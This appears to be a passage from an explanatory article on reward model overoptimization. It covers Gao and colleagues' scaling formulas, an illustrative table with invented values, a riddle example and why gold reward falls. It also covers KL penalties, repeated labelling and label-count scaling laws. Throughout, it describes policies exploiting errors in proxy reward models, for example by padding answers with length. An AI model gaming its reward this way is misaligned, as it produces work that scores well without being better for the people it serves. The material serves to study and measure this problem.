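For both methods, the gold reward first rose and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The gold reward, measured from the starting policy's average, was close to

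$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

The constant α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly errors in the proxy reduce that gain. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it held when they later tested it with 60,000.

The next table illustrates the formula with invented values. Both proxies have α = 1, with β = 0.25 for the better one and β = 0.5 for the worse one. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is $\ln n-(n-1)/n$. The gains are in standard deviations of the gold reward.

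| Answers to choose from | $d$ | Gold gain, better proxy | Gold gain, worse proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 | −0.52 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 | −1.84 |

Generating about 150 answers is worthwhile with the better proxy, but with the worse one the best number is about six, and choosing from 150 loses the entire gain. The proxy's own score doesn't show this loss, because it keeps rising down the table.

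### A riddle with no clean answer

One of Gao and colleagues' prompts was the riddle of what is full of holes but still holds water. Of ten answers, a small proxy reward model scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and its gold score was 0.48. Of a hundred answers, the proxy scored a description of a tornado highest, at 0.90, but its gold score was −0.34.

With 30,000 answers, the proxy picked a description of a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55. Results for single prompts are erratic, and the curves are smooth only when averaged over many prompts. The gold reward also has a weakness here, since it rates a pothole slightly above the standard answer to the riddle. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out such errors, where the labels themselves differ from what people want.

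### Why the gold reward falls

Random noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall in gold reward. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. On average, half of any high proxy score then comes from the gold reward and half from noise. Stronger selection would improve the gold reward by less than the proxy predicts, but would still improve it.

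A fall requires another kind of error. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to answers that differ from those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the labelled pairs, the proxy could learn to reward length. Strong optimisation would then produce answers so long that added length no longer goes with better quality.

Overoptimization also occurs in methods that do not train a separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also describes these methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold reward. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline in win rates and may have made it worse.

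### Penalties and repeated labelling

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty did not raise the gold reward at any given distance from the starting model. The penalty, a seemingly natural remedy because it keeps a language model close to its starting point, only made training settle earlier, which had the same effect as stopping early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

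Stopping early avoids the decline but gives up any further gain, and the right place to stop depends on the reward model. Reinforcement learning reached a gold reward similar to best-of-n's at a much larger KL divergence, so a KL limit that suits one method may not suit the other.

Gao and colleagues also estimated the benefit of collecting new labels and training a new reward model several times along the way. If $k$ reward models each cover an equal part of the distance $d$, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gold reward of

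$$\beta d\ln k$$

With β at 0.25 and $d$ at 4, two rounds would add 0.69 and four would add 1.39. They did not test this prediction, which assumes that α and β stay the same. Each new reward model must therefore be as good near the current policy as the first one was near the starting policy, and that probably takes many new labels each round. The estimate shows what extra labels might achieve, but not that spreading a fixed number of labels over several rounds would help.

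### How much optimisation the labels support

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer labels led to lower gold rewards and more over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than guessing.

Training repeatedly on the same labels helped much less than adding new ones. A model that gives each answer a 50% chance of being preferred has a loss of 0.693. Training once on 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686, and training on them four times reduced it to 0.684. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655. The threshold of 2,000 is not universal, since simulated robots in 2017 learned from 700 labels, but their goals were much simpler than judging answers to all kinds of prompts.

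Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026). They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold reward and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach with up to 8,192 answers for each of 128 new prompts.

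This peak followed the formula $a+b\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $a$ and $b$ are constants. By this formula, half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons is reached by about 10,000. A further improvement equal to that half would take about 15 million comparisons in total.

Their theory explains why the gain slows down so much. Comparisons are informative only about answers that somebody judged, and $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of many random answers is only slightly better than the best of half as many. With σ as the spread in quality, $K$ as the KL divergence, and $p$ as the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt, the gain is at most

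$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Suppose $p$ is 1%. With 1,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 3.0, so the gain is at most 2.5σ, and increasing the KL divergence beyond 3.0 does not raise this limit. With 10,000 comparisons, the gain is at most 3.3σ, and the KL threshold is 5.3. A policy trained on fewer labels should therefore stay closer to its starting point.

The measurements fit the formula well, but they don't show whether the peak varies with $\sqrt{\ln M}$ or $\ln M$. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak and $\ln M$ explained 99.0%. For the larger proxies, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ fitted better. When the labels included Bradley-Terry noise, which changed about a third of them, $\ln M$ fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy.

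Aouad and colleagues enlarged the training set by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. The smallest set covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000, so part of the improvement may come from the greater variety of prompts. They used no human labels and trained no policies, so the formula remains untested for RLHF as companies practise it.

### Labels that the count leaves out

Several methods, including PEBBLE and Google DeepMind's online method, save labels by getting more training out of each one. This extra training also gives the policy more chances to exploit errors in the reward model. PEBBLE and the DeepMind method collect new labels during training, which should limit this problem, but the risk returns when training continues after the label budget runs out.

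The predicted reward can keep rising after the agent has stopped improving. This is easy to see in a benchmark, because the true reward is available throughout training, and researchers can report the best score reached. Outside a benchmark, a person has to judge whether the agent is still improving.

Checking the agent's behaviour also takes human judgements. Suppose a new version of the agent wins 55% of comparisons against the previous version. Distinguishing this from an even split takes about 400 comparisons, which gives a margin of error of about five percentage points. If the agent was trained on 100 labels, a single check might take four times as many. Larger improvements take fewer comparisons to detect, and a person can spot a robot that has stopped cleaning by watching one video. But when the decline is gradual, the checks can take more human work than the training did.
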